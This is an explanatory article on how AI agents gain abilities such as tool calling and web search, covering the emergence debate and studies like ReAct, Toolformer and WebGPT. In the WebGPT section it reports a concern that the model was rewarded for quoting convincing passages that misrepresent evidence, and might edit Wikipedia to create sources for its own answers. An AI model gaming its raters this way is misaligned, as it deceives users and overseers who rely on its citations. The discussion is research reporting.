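# Engineered and emergent abilities in AI agents: web search, archive lookup, coding and tool use

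## What "engineered" and "emergent" mean for an AI agent

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop with tools. The model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict what comes next. In the loop, it can call a search engine, read the results and choose its next step, repeating this until it writes an answer. Agents now search the web, look up old versions of pages, write and run programs, and repair faulty software. Developers built some of these abilities on purpose. Others came from the model's size and the text it learned from, and a few appeared during training without anyone having specified them. Researchers call abilities that nobody built in "emergent", but they use the word in two different ways. Since 2023, they have argued over whether the most striking examples come from the models or from how people score the models.

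### The parts of an agent

An agent has four parts: a pretrained model, the further training on top of it, a tool interface and a harness.

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. A neural network starts as a mathematical function whose parameters are random numbers. An algorithm repeatedly adjusts these numbers so that the network gets better at predicting the next word of its training text. Programmers write this algorithm, but they don't enter facts or rules of grammar, and they find out afterwards what the finished model can do. This is why *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, an explainer from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes a new model's abilities as "discovered, not designed".

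Post-training is all the training that follows pre-training. In supervised fine-tuning, developers choose examples of good behaviour and train the model to reproduce them. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task many times, a scoring program rewards the successful attempts, and the algorithm makes the steps behind them more likely. For agents, the reward often comes only at the end of an attempt. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which the agent works for up to a fixed number of turns and a verifier then scores the whole record of its steps, called the trajectory. In the simplest version, individual steps are not scored.

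After all this training, the model still only produces text. The tool interface is the set of named actions, with their inputs and outputs, that a developer lets it use. The harness is the ordinary software around the model that carries out those actions and returns the results. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, about its coding agent Codex, uses "harness" for the part that supplies the loop and the execution logic. A harness also has to manage how much text the model takes in at each turn. InfoQ's *OpenAI Begins Article Series on Codex CLI Internals* (2026) reports that OpenAI worked out some of its methods for this only after users had reported bugs. It also notes that the Codex harness can drive models from other makers. A developer can therefore change the model or the harness without changing the other, and it can be hard to tell from the outside which one changed.

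### One request through the loop

Suppose a user asks whether a certain museum is open next Monday. The harness sends the model the question, standing instructions and a description of the tools, including a web search that takes a query as its only input. The model can answer from memory, or it can write a structured request that names the search tool and fills in a query, such as the museum's name with "opening hours" and the date. After writing a request, the model stops. Software outside the model runs the search, adds the results to the conversation and calls the model again with the longer text. If the results give the normal hours but Monday is a public holiday, the model may write a second request. Otherwise it writes the answer, and the loop ends.

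*How tool use works*, part of Anthropic's developer documentation for its Claude models, describes tool use as a contract in which the developer specifies the operations and Claude determines when and how to call them. It adds that "the model never runs anything on its own". According to Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude*, web search runs on the company's servers, while a function defined by a developer runs in that developer's application.

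Zhu and colleagues describe the loop in notation that separates the model's part exactly from the rest. At turn *t*, the model has a history containing the task, every action so far and every observation that came back. It uses this history to produce an action, and the environment returns the next observation. The model chooses the action, while the developer and the outside world determine which actions are available and what they return. The developer has to provide web access, because pretraining can't give a model a live connection to a museum's website. The model decides whether to search, words the query and uses the results, so a search tool helps only if the model calls it.

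### Three sources of an ability

An engineered ability is one that developers set out to produce, through an interface, a harness, chosen training data or a reward. A scale-emergent ability is absent in smaller models and present in larger ones, and could not be predicted from the smaller models' results. A training by-product is a behaviour that appears during deliberate training although no example or reward specified it.

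Zhu and colleagues give a good example of an ability that arose as a by-product of training. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small four-billion-parameter model, by reinforcement learning on whole-task reward. They then placed the original and trained versions in identical mid-task situations, drew sixteen possible next actions from each, and scored them. The tasks were multi-turn coding and FrozenLake, a simple game of crossing a grid without falling through the ice. The trained version made the better choice in only 46.8% of the coding situations and 42.8% of the game situations, so its individual steps were, if anything, slightly worse. But when the researchers inserted a wrong action just beforehand, the trained version chose better in 67.3% of the coding situations and 65.7% of the game situations. The reward was based only on finished tasks, yet training mostly improved recovery from mistakes.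 Nobody had specified that ability, though "unintended" would be too strong a word for it, because recovering from mistakes helps to earn the reward.

Most of what an agent does has more than one source. In the museum example, a developer engineered the search tool, but the skill of wording a query could come from pretraining, post-training on search tasks, or both. The labels "engineered" and "emergent" therefore fit the parts of an ability better than the whole.

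### Two meanings of "emergent"

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, which became the field's most common definition. They added that such an ability could not have been predicted by extending the trend from smaller models. In their best-known example, GPT-3 and LaMDA scored close to zero on a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication while their training computation grew by several orders of magnitude. GPT-3's score then rose sharply at 13 billion parameters and LaMDA's at 68 billion. For three-digit addition alone, Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in their survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, cite an accuracy of 1% at 6 billion parameters, 8% at 13 billion and 80% at 175 billion.

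Wei and colleagues describe a second case, in which specialists misread a lack of improvement with scale. In the Word in Context test, a model must judge whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. With one worked example in the prompt, GPT-3 did no better than chance, even at 175 billion parameters. Its developers suspected the model's design was the cause and suggested trying another kind. Google later trained PaLM, a model of the same general design, at 540 billion parameters, and it scored above chance.

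Other researchers call an ability emergent simply because nobody explicitly trained the model for it. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) describe this usage in *Large Language Models and Emergence* and list analogical and legal reasoning among the examples. CSET extends it to every ability a neural network acquires, since people design only the network's structure and training algorithm. That may be true, but the label then can't distinguish some acquired abilities from others. Wei and colleagues themselves come close to defining emergence as a lack of explicit training when they remark that the tasks in question are "not explicitly included in pre-training".

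An ability can be emergent in one sense but not the other. In the experiment by Zhu and colleagues, recovery from errors appeared without anyone specifying it, in a model whose size never changed. Wei and colleagues describe a different case, instruction tuning, in which developers deliberately fine-tune a model on many tasks phrased as instructions so that it will follow new ones. In one set of experiments, this made models of 8 billion parameters or fewer worse and helped only at around 100 billion, so the ability was both engineered and scale-emergent. Another group soon produced the same behaviour in smaller models of a different design, which showed that the threshold was specific to one approach. Wei and colleagues allow for this when they write that the scale at which an ability appears is not a fixed property of it.

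### The measurement objection

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo of Stanford University proposed in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of the jumps came from the scoring. They observed that most of the tests gave no partial credit, so a model that got four digits of a five-digit sum right scored the same as one that wrote nonsense.

For example, a ten-step task might be scored as a success only if every step succeeds. If the steps are independent and each has the same chance *p* of success, the chance of completing the task is *p*^10. The table gives this chance for four successive models, with a fifty-step task for comparison.

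| Chance that one step succeeds | Average steps right out of ten | Ten-step task succeeds | Fifty-step task succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5 | 0.1% | practically never |
| 0.80 | 8 | 11% | about 0.001% |
| 0.95 | 9.5 | 60% | 8% |
| 0.99 | 9.9 | 90% | 61% |

The largest gain per step, from 0.50 to 0.80, adds little to the score for the ten-step task. The next gain is half as big but raises that score by 49 points. Anyone who looked only at finished tasks would conclude that the third model had suddenly learned to do something the first two could not. On a test of only twenty tasks, the first model would almost certainly score zero, even though it has a small chance of completing each one.

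Schaeffer and colleagues make the same argument about tokens, the fragments of words or numbers that a model writes one at a time. If the chance *p* of a correct token rises smoothly with model size, the chance that all *L* tokens of an answer are correct is roughly *p*^*L*, which turns sharply upward when *L* is large. They tested this on the GPT-3 family with two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Accuracy jumped when they counted only fully correct answers, but performance improved smoothly when they scored the same answers by the number of wrong tokens. Adding more test questions showed that even the small models scored above chance. They also found that over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities in BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 language tasks, appeared under two all-or-nothing measures, exact string match and multiple-choice grade.

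Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this, warning that exact matching "may disguise compounding incremental improvements as emergence". But they thought this explanation was incomplete, since jumps also appeared in classification tasks, where the answer is a single choice.

### Why the objection weighs more on agents

A short factual answer has few places to go wrong, but an agent may make dozens of tool calls, and a typical benchmark then gives the whole task a single pass or fail. Scoring a long chain of steps this way makes steady progress look like a leap.

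Agents complicate the distinction further because developers can raise the success rate of each step without changing the model. If a team rewrites its tool descriptions and error messages, and the chance of success per step rises from 0.80 to 0.95, the success rate on a ten-step task rises from 11% to 60%. To an outsider, the model seems to have acquired a new ability, although all of the improvement came from the harness. When a larger model arrives together with a new harness, it is just as easy to credit the model with the gains from both.

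The formula assumes that steps are independent, which Schaeffer and colleagues say in a footnote is not strictly true even for tokens. For agents the evidence is mixed. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), the error rate per step stayed stable as the puzzle Towers of Hanoi grew longer, as the formula requires. However, every prompt in that system included the correct strategy, which few real tasks provide. The review *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) gathers cases in which agents get the large majority of single tool calls right and still fail the whole task. It suggests that long runs fail more often than a constant error rate would predict, because most agents are poor at noticing and undoing an early mistake. *World-Model Collapse as a Phase Transition* (2026) reports a sharper departure from the formula. As tasks in three controlled environments grew more complex,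 agents went from reliable success to collapse within a narrow range, and they generally lost track of the state of the task before they made their first invalid move.

Zhu and colleagues present contrary evidence. Starting from identical situations just after an error, their trained model finished 38.5% of the coding tasks, against 22.9% for the original, so an agent can fail a step and still complete the task. Their training curves are a bigger problem for the measurement objection. On the coding task, the reward for whole tasks rose by 0.331 during training while the average score of single steps fell by 0.097. A researcher using the smoother, step-by-step measure would have recorded a decline while the agent was getting better at completing tasks.

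### Where the dispute stands

Critics of Schaeffer and colleagues object to the smooth measure itself, which counts wrong tokens. Berti and colleagues give the example of 4237 + 5487 = 9724, where a model that answers 2724 gets only one token wrong but is off by 7,000. On a word-unscrambling task, *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) shows that the count of wrong tokens correlates poorly with exact correctness, so a good forecast of one would be a bad forecast of the other. CSET also objects that researchers worked out the smooth measures only after the jumps had appeared. Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* reports Jason Wei's reply that in arithmetic only the right answer matters. That is a fair point about usefulness, but it doesn't settle whether the jumps can be predicted.

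The stronger reply is that some jumps remain under a smoother measure. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du and colleagues (2024) tested models of 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on two multiple-choice exams throughout training. They recorded accuracy, the probability each model gave to the correct answer, and the Brier score, a continuous measure of prediction error that Schaeffer and colleagues had used to make jumps disappear. All three measures stayed flat until the model's pretraining loss, its general prediction error, fell below a certain point, and then improved. Berti and colleagues also describe work by Gu and colleagues (2025), who mixed invented biographies into web text and found sharp thresholds in how much the models learned from them, even on a continuous measure.

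A broad statistical study by Sun and Wang (2025), which Berti and colleagues summarise, did not find the sharp transition that Wei and colleagues had described. It covered 1,186 models on six benchmarks and 4,569 models on six harder ones, and all twelve showed continuous curves with dips and waves. Averaging over thousands of differently trained models would smooth out thresholds that fall in different places, so the result counts against a universal threshold more than against jumps in any one family of models.

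*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation that fits much of both sides. Most scaling curves use one training run per model size. Zhao and colleagues trained hundreds of copies of small models on a form of addition, with copies differing only in their random starting points, and tested them on numbers longer than any in training. At many sizes the copies fell into two groups, those that had learned the method and those that had not. The share that had learned it grew gradually with size, so a curve drawn from one run per size could look smooth or abrupt depending on which copies it included.

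They then tried a version of this on real language models, wiping the top layers of two Qwen models and retraining 80 copies of each on a mixture of news text and exam questions. The smaller model, with half a billion parameters, showed the same split. Some copies scored near zero because they could not manage the answer format, while others scored at chance or above. The split persisted under a continuous measure. The larger model, with 1.5 billion parameters, reliably reached chance or better. These are small models, and the second experiment only imitates independent training runs, because hundreds of full runs of a large model would cost too much. It is unknown whether the largest models behave this way.

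Krakauer and colleagues argue that a claim of emergence needs evidence that the network has reorganised internally, giving it a simpler mechanism that explains the behaviour. They think the debate over the shape of test-score curves is misplaced, because no curve can provide that evidence. Berti and colleagues adopt this standard and concede that most of the 137 abilities on Wei and colleagues' list have never been tested against it.

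So in 2026 the strong positions on both sides look weak. All-or-nothing scoring accounts for many of the original examples, probably most of them, but after Du and Zhao it is hard to maintain that it accounts for every jump. It is just as hard to maintain that an ability switches on at a fixed model size. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) still describes reliable prediction of task performance from scale as a challenge. Nearly all of this evidence comes from arithmetic, exam questions and similar tasks with single answers. The collapse of long-running agents described above came from making the tasks more complex, not from making the model bigger.

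### Four questions for each ability

The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) proposes that a claim of emergence is stronger if it holds up under a different measure, a different subset of the test data and a different prompt, and if someone can identify a mechanism. For an agent, the check should also cover the tool interface and the harness, since either may account for the ability.

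1. What did developers add? The answer may be a tool, a change to the harness, a set of training examples or a reward. It depends on what the developer has published, and companies tend to describe their interfaces more fully than their training data.

2. What could the model do without the addition? This calls for the same model with one component taken away, a test known as an ablation. Without its search tool, the model in the museum example could still word a sensible query. It would have no way to send it.

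3. Does the ability change with scale? One model at each size is thin evidence, given what Zhao and colleagues found. For an agent the comparison also has to hold the harness fixed and, where possible, score the separate steps as well as the finished task.

4. Does it reach beyond what the training covered? Adding numbers longer than any in the training set is a clean case, because the researchers chose the training set and knew its limits. With a commercial agent, outsiders seldom know what the training contained, so a website or a tool that looks new to them may not have been new to the model.

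## Calling a tool: choosing an action and filling in its inputs

Searching the web, opening an old page and running a program all start with a structured request like the one in the museum example. Developers call this step function calling. The model has to decide whether any of the available tools would help, pick one, and work out what inputs to give it.

### One call from start to finish

OpenAI's developer documentation illustrates function calling with a weather tool. The developer sends the model a user's question about today's weather in Paris, together with a description of the tool. The model never receives the tool's code, so it must rely on the description alone.

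| Part of the description | In the example | Use to the model |
|---|---|---|
| Name | `get_weather` | What to write in order to call the tool |
| Purpose | Gets the current temperature for a place | When the tool would help |
| Input | `location`, a piece of text, with "Bogotá, Colombia" as a sample | What to fill in, and in what style |
| Rules | The call must include `location` and nothing else | What counts as a valid request |

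From this the model should produce a short piece of structured text containing the name `get_weather` and the input `{"location": "Paris, France"}`. The user never mentioned France, but the model can add it because the sample gives a city and a country, and because it learned where Paris is from its training text. The developer's program might return `{"temperature_c": 14}`, and the model then states the temperature in an ordinary sentence.

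A well-formed call isn't always evidence of skill. By default the model decides whether to use a tool, but developers can control this through OpenAI's `tool_choice` setting. The example also turns on strict mode, in which OpenAI's software makes the model's output match the declared inputs. This prevents the model from misspelling the input name "location", but it can still enter the wrong place, such as a different Paris from the one the user meant.

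*Function calling and other API updates* (2023) announced that OpenAI had fine-tuned two models both to detect when a function was needed and to answer with text that fitted the function's description. OpenAI had therefore engineered the decision to call a function as well as the format of the call. But on the day of the announcement, the programmer Simon Willison (2023) pointed out that the new feature was in effect the ReAct pattern. Researchers had elicited that pattern from a language model eight months earlier using only a prompt.

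### What prompting alone could draw out

*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) used PaLM, Google's 540-billion-parameter model, without changing its parameters. The prompt contained a few handwritten worked examples, each alternating between a thought, an action and its result, followed by a new question. The model could take three actions. `search` returned the first five sentences of the Wikipedia page with a given name, or a list of similar names if no such page existed. `lookup` returned the next sentence on the page that contained a given phrase, much like a browser's find command. `finish` submitted an answer.

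With three to six examples, the model could operate this interface, but it did not get much better at the tasks. On FEVER, where the model must judge whether Wikipedia supports a claim, ReAct scored 60.9%, compared with 57.1% for the same model answering from memory. On HotpotQA, whose questions need facts from two or more pages, ReAct scored 27.4%, compared with 28.7% from memory. The researchers read 50 of the failed HotpotQA attempts and attributed 47% to faulty reasoning, including loops where the model kept repeating the same thought and action, and another 23% to searches that returned nothing useful.

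The researchers also tested PaLM at 8 and 62 billion parameters. On HotpotQA, ReAct was the worst of four prompting methods at both sizes. After they fine-tuned these models on 3,000 successful ReAct attempts, the method became the best of the four, and the fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter ReAct model beat every prompting method at 62 billion. These results suggest that this kind of tool use doesn't require a very large model, and that the smaller models mainly lacked the ability to pick up the procedure from a handful of examples.

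So pretraining had supplied a good deal, but it's less clear what. *ReAct* reported its largest gain on ALFWorld, a text game of household chores, where a prompt with one or two examples beat methods trained by imitation or reinforcement learning by 34 points. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) attributes success on tasks like this to how closely the worked examples resemble the new problem. It also reports that ReAct was sensitive to changes as trivial as replacing words with synonyms. On this account, pretraining gave the model a strong ability to continue a pattern, and the examples supplied much of the knowledge about which action to choose. This objection is probably weaker for the Wikipedia tasks, where six examples have to cover questions on any subject.

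### Training on self-made examples

A few months later, Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Toolformer*, tried to build the habit into a much smaller model, GPT-J, which has 6.7 billion parameters. They wanted to avoid paying people to label good and bad calls. Their five tools were a calculator, a calendar, a Wikipedia search, a translator and a question-answering system, and they worked in four steps:

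1. They showed GPT-J a few handwritten examples for each tool and prompted it to insert calls into ordinary web text.
2. They ran the calls it proposed.
3. They kept a call only if its result made the next few words of the text easier to predict.
4. They fine-tuned GPT-J on the same text with the surviving calls in place.

The third step does the work of a human labeller. For each call, Schick and colleagues computed the model's prediction error, or loss, over the words that followed. The loss is the sum of −log *p* over the next tokens, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The first five tokens count in the proportions 5:4:3:2:1 and later ones don't count at all. *L*⁺ is the loss when the model has seen the call and its result. *L*⁻ is the loss without any call, or with the call but no result, whichever is smaller. They kept the call if

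*L*⁻ − *L*⁺ ≥ τ,

where τ is a threshold they set for each tool. Taking the smaller of the two losses stops a call from earning credit just because its wording hints at the answer.

In a sentence about the length of the Nile, a call to the question-answering tool cut the loss by 2.08. In a medical text that mentioned 85 patients (23%), the model generated a call to divide 85 by 23, and the result made prediction slightly worse. The filter is imperfect because it measures whether a call helps prediction, not whether the result is relevant. A search prompted by a slogan about a "fast train to success" returned a passage about a pop single and still cut the loss by 0.92. For the calculator, more than a million documents yielded only a few thousand useful calls.

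The researchers tested the finished model with its tools on and off, which is an unusually clean ablation. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Test | Original GPT-J | Toolformer, tools off | Toolformer, tools on | GPT-3 (175 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completing factual statements (T-REx) | 31.9 | 34.9 | 53.5 | 39.8 |
| Arithmetic word problems (ASDiv) | 7.5 | 14.8 | 40.4 | 14.0 |
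| Questions about dates (Dateset) | 3.9 | 5.9 | 27.3 | 0.8 |
| General questions (WebQS) | 18.5 | 18.9 | 26.3 | 29.0 |

Most of the gain disappears without the tools, so the training taught the model more about using tools than about answering unaided. Arithmetic is a partial exception, because the model's score nearly doubled even with the calculator switched off. Schick and colleagues suspect that it learned some arithmetic from reading so many worked calls.

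Part of the gain in the table comes from a rule the researchers set rather than from the model's own decisions. Normally a language model calls a tool only when the marker that opens a call is its most likely next token. Under that rule, Toolformer called a tool on 8.5% of the WebQS questions and scored 19.3. The researchers instead triggered a call whenever the marker was among the ten most likely tokens, which raised the calling rate to 100% and the score to 26.3. Under the stricter rule, the model tended to skip calls it didn't need. On the T-REx statements where it made no call, it scored 44.3, well above its average of 34.9 with tools off. The looser rule removed this selectivity by making the model call a tool nearly every time.

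Schick and colleagues repeated the training on four smaller models and reported that the ability to use the tools "only emerges at around 775M parameters". Below that size, most tools made no difference, though Wikipedia search did help, possibly because it is easy to use. With ReAct prompting, a model eighty times larger still ranked last in its comparison. The tasks differ, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but they make it hard to believe that models become able to use tools at a single size. The size depends on how much help the developers give.

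In ReAct, pretraining let a very large model copy a procedure it had just been shown. In Toolformer, a much smaller pretrained model could already propose sensible calls, and its next-word predictions were good enough to sort the useful ones from the rest. The Toolformer researchers supplied the tools, the filter and the extra training, but they generated the calls for each tool separately, so the training examples never showed one tool's output feeding another.

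### Forecasting which model will use tools best

Some researchers still describe tool use as an ability that arrives abruptly. *Predicting Emergent Tool Use in LLMs Before It Emerges* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, AAAI 2026) calls it a "canonical emergent ability", which by their account is absent early in training and then strong once a model passes some threshold in scale, data or training method. Developers comparing several training recipes would then be unable to tell which was best for tool use without paying to train with all of them. Zhang and colleagues therefore looked for ordinary tests without tools that would rank the recipes early.

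They trained models of 1.8 and 7 billion parameters in six configurations each, combining two learning-rate schedules (plans for how strongly each training step changes the model) with three ways of filtering the training text. They then fine-tuned every model for five passes over Glaive, a public dataset of function calls, using LoRA, a low-compute method that trains a small set of added parameters. They scored the models on T-Eval, which tests tool use, and CIBench, which tests use of a code interpreter.

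For the forecast they started with 42 candidate benchmarks, which they call proxy tasks, and rated them in two ways:

- Alignment is the correlation between scores on the proxy and scores on T-Eval, across 34 existing models.
- Consistency is a ratio of two variances. The top is how much scores on the proxy varied among five small models trained on different data sources. The bottom is how much they varied among three small models trained on different random portions of one source. A high ratio means the proxy responds to real differences more than to chance.

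C3, a Chinese reading-comprehension test, had a consistency of about 57, and OCNLI, a Chinese inference test, had 0.88, so chance moved OCNLI scores more than the data did. The forecast for a configuration is a weighted average of its proxy scores. Each weight is proportional to alignment times consistency, with consistency first mapped to between 0 and 1.

Six configurations make 15 pairs, and Zhang and colleagues counted how many pairs each forecast put in the wrong order. Random guessing would get about 7.5 wrong.

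| Forecast | 1.8B, T-Eval | 1.8B, CIBench | 7B, T-Eval | 7B, CIBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted proxies | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Plain average of proxies | 6 | 8 | 5 | 5 |
| Prediction error on held-out text | 6 | 10 | 8 | 9 |
| Scaling-law extrapolation | 10 | 8 | 10 | 11 |

The weighted forecast clearly beats the others, most of which do no better than guessing. But these figures come from the checkpoint at 3.6 trillion tokens, when pretraining was finished and only fine-tuning remained. At the first checkpoint, after 0.5 trillion tokens, the forecast got five pairs wrong at 1.8 billion parameters and three at 7 billion.

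The early result for the larger model is better than it looks. At 0.5 trillion tokens, configurations that differed only in their learning-rate schedule had identical proxy scores, presumably because the schedules had not yet diverged. The count treats those three ties as errors, and they are the only errors at 7 billion parameters, so after about a seventh of pretraining the forecast had correctly ordered every pair trained on different text. All the counts are uncertain, though, because some of the final gaps are tiny. Two of the 1.8-billion-parameter models scored 22.30 and 22.35 on T-Eval, and without margins of error it's hard to know whether a second run would give the same order.

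Reasoning tests aligned most closely with tool use. Zhang and colleagues count coding tests such as HumanEval and MBPP in this group, along with the mathematics tests GSM8K and MATH. Some exam-style benchmarks also ranked high. But HumanEval and GSM8K scores are unstable early in training, so the researchers measured consistency on six other tasks, mostly Chinese reading, inference and exam questions. The forecast needs a consistency score for each proxy, so it has to rely on tasks like these. Coding and mathematics tests are therefore less useful for early forecasts, although they are the best guide to tool use among finished models.

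### Does that make tool use emergent?

The experiment gives little support to the label "emergent". Zhang and colleagues report that tool use was "negligible before fine-tuning" in all their models, so the ability appeared when they trained the models on a dataset of function calls, which is a clear case of engineering. A skill that depends on a format the model has rarely or never seen would be expected to appear suddenly once the model is trained on that format.

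Size did matter a great deal. The same fine-tuning produced these ranges across the six configurations:

| Model size | T-Eval | CIBench |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8 billion parameters | 21.9 to 23.9 | 17.4 to 18.6 |
| 7 billion parameters | 56.2 to 59.5 | 44.9 to 48.0 |

Choosing a different recipe changed the T-Eval score by two or three points, while moving to the larger model added more than thirty. Fine-tuning evidently achieved more when the model had been pretrained at a larger scale. But two sizes are too few to locate a threshold, because a straight line, a gentle curve and a sudden jump can all pass through two points. The smaller models also scored above zero. The forecast's success is further evidence against the unpredictability that Wei and colleagues' definition requires, but it isn't decisive, because the forecast ranks models of the same size and doesn't predict the size at which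 tool use will become good.

### How developers train the skill now

*Agentic Tool Use in Large Language Models* (Hu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes three approaches. Researchers first prompted frozen models. This was flexible, but it was slow, used many tokens and was unreliable on long tasks. They then fine-tuned models on examples of good calls. Models learned little from fixed examples about exploring or recovering from errors, so from about 2024 researchers increasingly turned to reinforcement learning. Hu and colleagues expect serious products to combine all three.

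The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes current practice in detail. Beam is a 501-billion-parameter model from Reflection AI, which makes models whose parameters anyone can download. Before post-training, Beam had no set format for tool calls, but it could act if the harness let it write commands for bash, a standard command line, as plain text. It scored 48.1% this way on Terminal-Bench Lite, a test of command-line tasks. Another untuned model, MiMo-V2.5-Pro, scored 10.2%, and two more, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Nemotron 3 Ultra, failed to work in this format. All three are larger than Beam, so size doesn't explain the difference. A likelier explanation is that Reflection AI had included software and terminal tasks in an intermediate stage of training, partly to prepare the model for reinforcement learning, so even Beam's ability to act before post-training was to some extent engineered.

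For general tool use, Reflection AI gathered tasks from open collections and commercial suppliers, many of them office work in fields such as finance, insurance and law. The tasks included 1,107 different tools in total, with an average of 61.9 available in each. Choosing the right tool from about sixty is much harder than deciding whether to call a single weather function.

Training began with example traces, which are complete records of a model carrying out tasks. Software checked that each trace called only tools that existed, that the inputs matched the tool's description, and that every call had exactly one reply. Model-based graders then rejected traces with useless or repeated calls, or with claims that the tool results did not support. Reflection AI kept traces from its own tasks only if they had earned full marks, and kept at most three per task.

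In the reinforcement learning that followed, the model earned a reward only if it met every criterion. The developers removed tasks that it could pass by guessing the answer from the prompt or by doing nothing. They also varied how the tools appeared. In half of the cases the model saw every tool's full description at the start, and in the other half it saw just three tools: one that listed the rest, one that described any of them on request and one that made the call. Some commercial harnesses do something similar to save space in the model's input. About 59% of the tasks also included a simulated user, whom the model had to question for missing details. These conversations averaged around 13 turns and 30 tool calls.

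The finished model scored 80.8% on MCP-Atlas, which tests calls to real tool servers, but only 36.1% on a customer-support benchmark set in a bank, where an agent must also find and apply the bank's rules. Reflection AI ran these tests on the fully trained model, so they can't show how much the general tool training contributed.

In *SENTINEL*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) test more narrowly what reinforcement learning adds. They argue that example traces teach call formats and common procedures, but that a model copying someone else's traces never has to deal with the situations its own mistakes create. In their system, one model studies the failed attempts of the model in training, and another writes new tasks aimed at those weaknesses. Typical failures in online retail were picking the wrong variant of a product (an error in the inputs) and finding the right order but never cancelling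 it (an error in the choice of action). With this training, a 4-billion-parameter model went from 66.4% to 74.9% on a retail customer-service benchmark, a larger gain than it made from reinforcement learning on general tasks.

Beam's training also had an unintended effect. Reflection AI had rewarded the model for asking follow-up questions when simulated users held back information, but Beam began asking them in ordinary conversations too, even when the user had already said enough. The company had to add two more graders to the reward for ordinary conversation, one that penalised needless questions and one that penalised holding back an answer.

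## Web search

An agent searches the web by calling a tool, so it has to choose the action and fill in the input, as with any other tool. The harder part is turning a question into queries and judging from unfamiliar pages whether it has found the answer. This depends on four things, which have different origins.

| Part of web search | Who or what supplies it |
|---|---|
| Access to a search engine | Developers, who connect the engine and decide what it returns |
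| The decision to search | The developer's instructions, and post-training that makes searching pay |
| The wording of queries | Pretraining, for the language and background knowledge, then post-training on search tasks |
| The use of what comes back | Pretraining, for reading comprehension, then post-training on search tasks |

Developers always engineer a model's access to the web, but the other parts of web search have become more emergent as training methods have changed. In 2021 OpenAI taught a model to browse by having it copy people. By 2025 several groups were letting models find their own ways of searching and rewarding them for good answers.

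### WebGPT: copying people

*WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton et al., 2021) fine-tuned GPT-3 to answer questions using a text-only browser that searched with Microsoft's Bing. Most of the questions came from "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. At each step the model received a written summary that included the question and the current part of the page, and replied with one command. It could search, follow a link, find a phrase on the page, scroll, go back, quote a passage or finish. The model's context was reset after each command, so the summary was its only record of earlier steps.

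The quote command saved a passage along with the page's title and domain name. When the model finished browsing, or reached a limit on its actions or on the length of its quotations, it wrote an answer from the question and the saved passages.

Nakano and colleagues wrote that pretrained GPT-3 could already understand a passage and combine several into an answer, but couldn't operate the browser because it didn't know the format of the commands. They therefore recorded about 6,000 demonstrations of people using the same browser and trained the model to issue the same commands. A year later, *ReAct* got a larger model to use a simpler Wikipedia interface with a handful of examples in the prompt, so at least some of what the demonstrations taught can probably be taught with few examples.

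A model that only copies people is unlikely to do much better than they do. The researchers also collected about 21,500 comparisons, in which a person looked at two of the model's answers to one question, with their quotations, and chose the better. They used most of these to train a reward model, a second network that gives an answer a score *r*. The scores are scaled so that, for two answers A and B,

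P(a person prefers A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*_A − *r*_B)).

A lead of one point means that people should prefer answer A about 73% of the time.

The reward model could provide the reward for reinforcement learning or pick the best of many attempts. People preferred the reinforcement-learned model's answers to the copying model's 58% of the time. When the copying model made 64 attempts and the reward model chose one, people preferred that answer to the copying model's single attempt 68% of the time. Adding reinforcement learning to this selection improved the results little. The best system, the 175-billion-parameter model with 64 attempts, beat the human demonstrators' own answers 56% of the time and the top-voted Reddit answers 69% of the time. So a good part of WebGPT's success came from ordinary software that ran the model many times and kept one result.

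Scores rose gradually with model size. Each doubling of the model's parameters added roughly 0.09 points, and each doubling of the demonstrations added about 0.13. The largest model is nearly eight doublings up from the smallest, which has 760 million parameters. If the trend held throughout, the largest would score about 0.7 points higher and be preferred to the smallest two to one. The measurements were noisy, but the ability doesn't seem to switch on at a certain size.

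The raters judged factual accuracy mainly from the quotations. Nakano and colleagues warned that this rewarded the model for picking passages that raters would find convincing, even when the passages misrepresented the evidence. They thought it would be worse if a model that could fill in web forms edited Wikipedia to create a source for its own answer. Reinforcement learning would probably strengthen this behavior if the model ever did it by chance. WebGPT could not edit pages because its tools only let it send queries and follow existing links.

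### Search-R1: a reward for the final answer

Demonstrations are expensive, and Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Search-R1*, did without them. They took small open models from the Qwen2.5 family and trained them by reinforcement learning on questions with known short answers. Each attempt went as follows:

1. The prompt told the model to reason first and then, if it lacked some knowledge, to write a search query between two markers. It could search as often as it wanted.
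2. When the closing marker appeared, software paused the model, ran the query and added the three best passages to the text.
3. The model read on from there. It could reason and search again, or write an answer between another pair of markers.
4. If it did neither, the software added the words "My action is not correct. Let me rethink." and let it continue.
5. The attempt ended with an answer, or after four actions.

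The engine searched a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, so this was a controlled imitation of web search. The reward depended only on whether the final answer exactly matched the reference answer, with no credit for searching, writing a sensible query or keeping to the format. This signal is much cruder than the one in *Toolformer*, which scored each call by how well its result helped predict the next few words.

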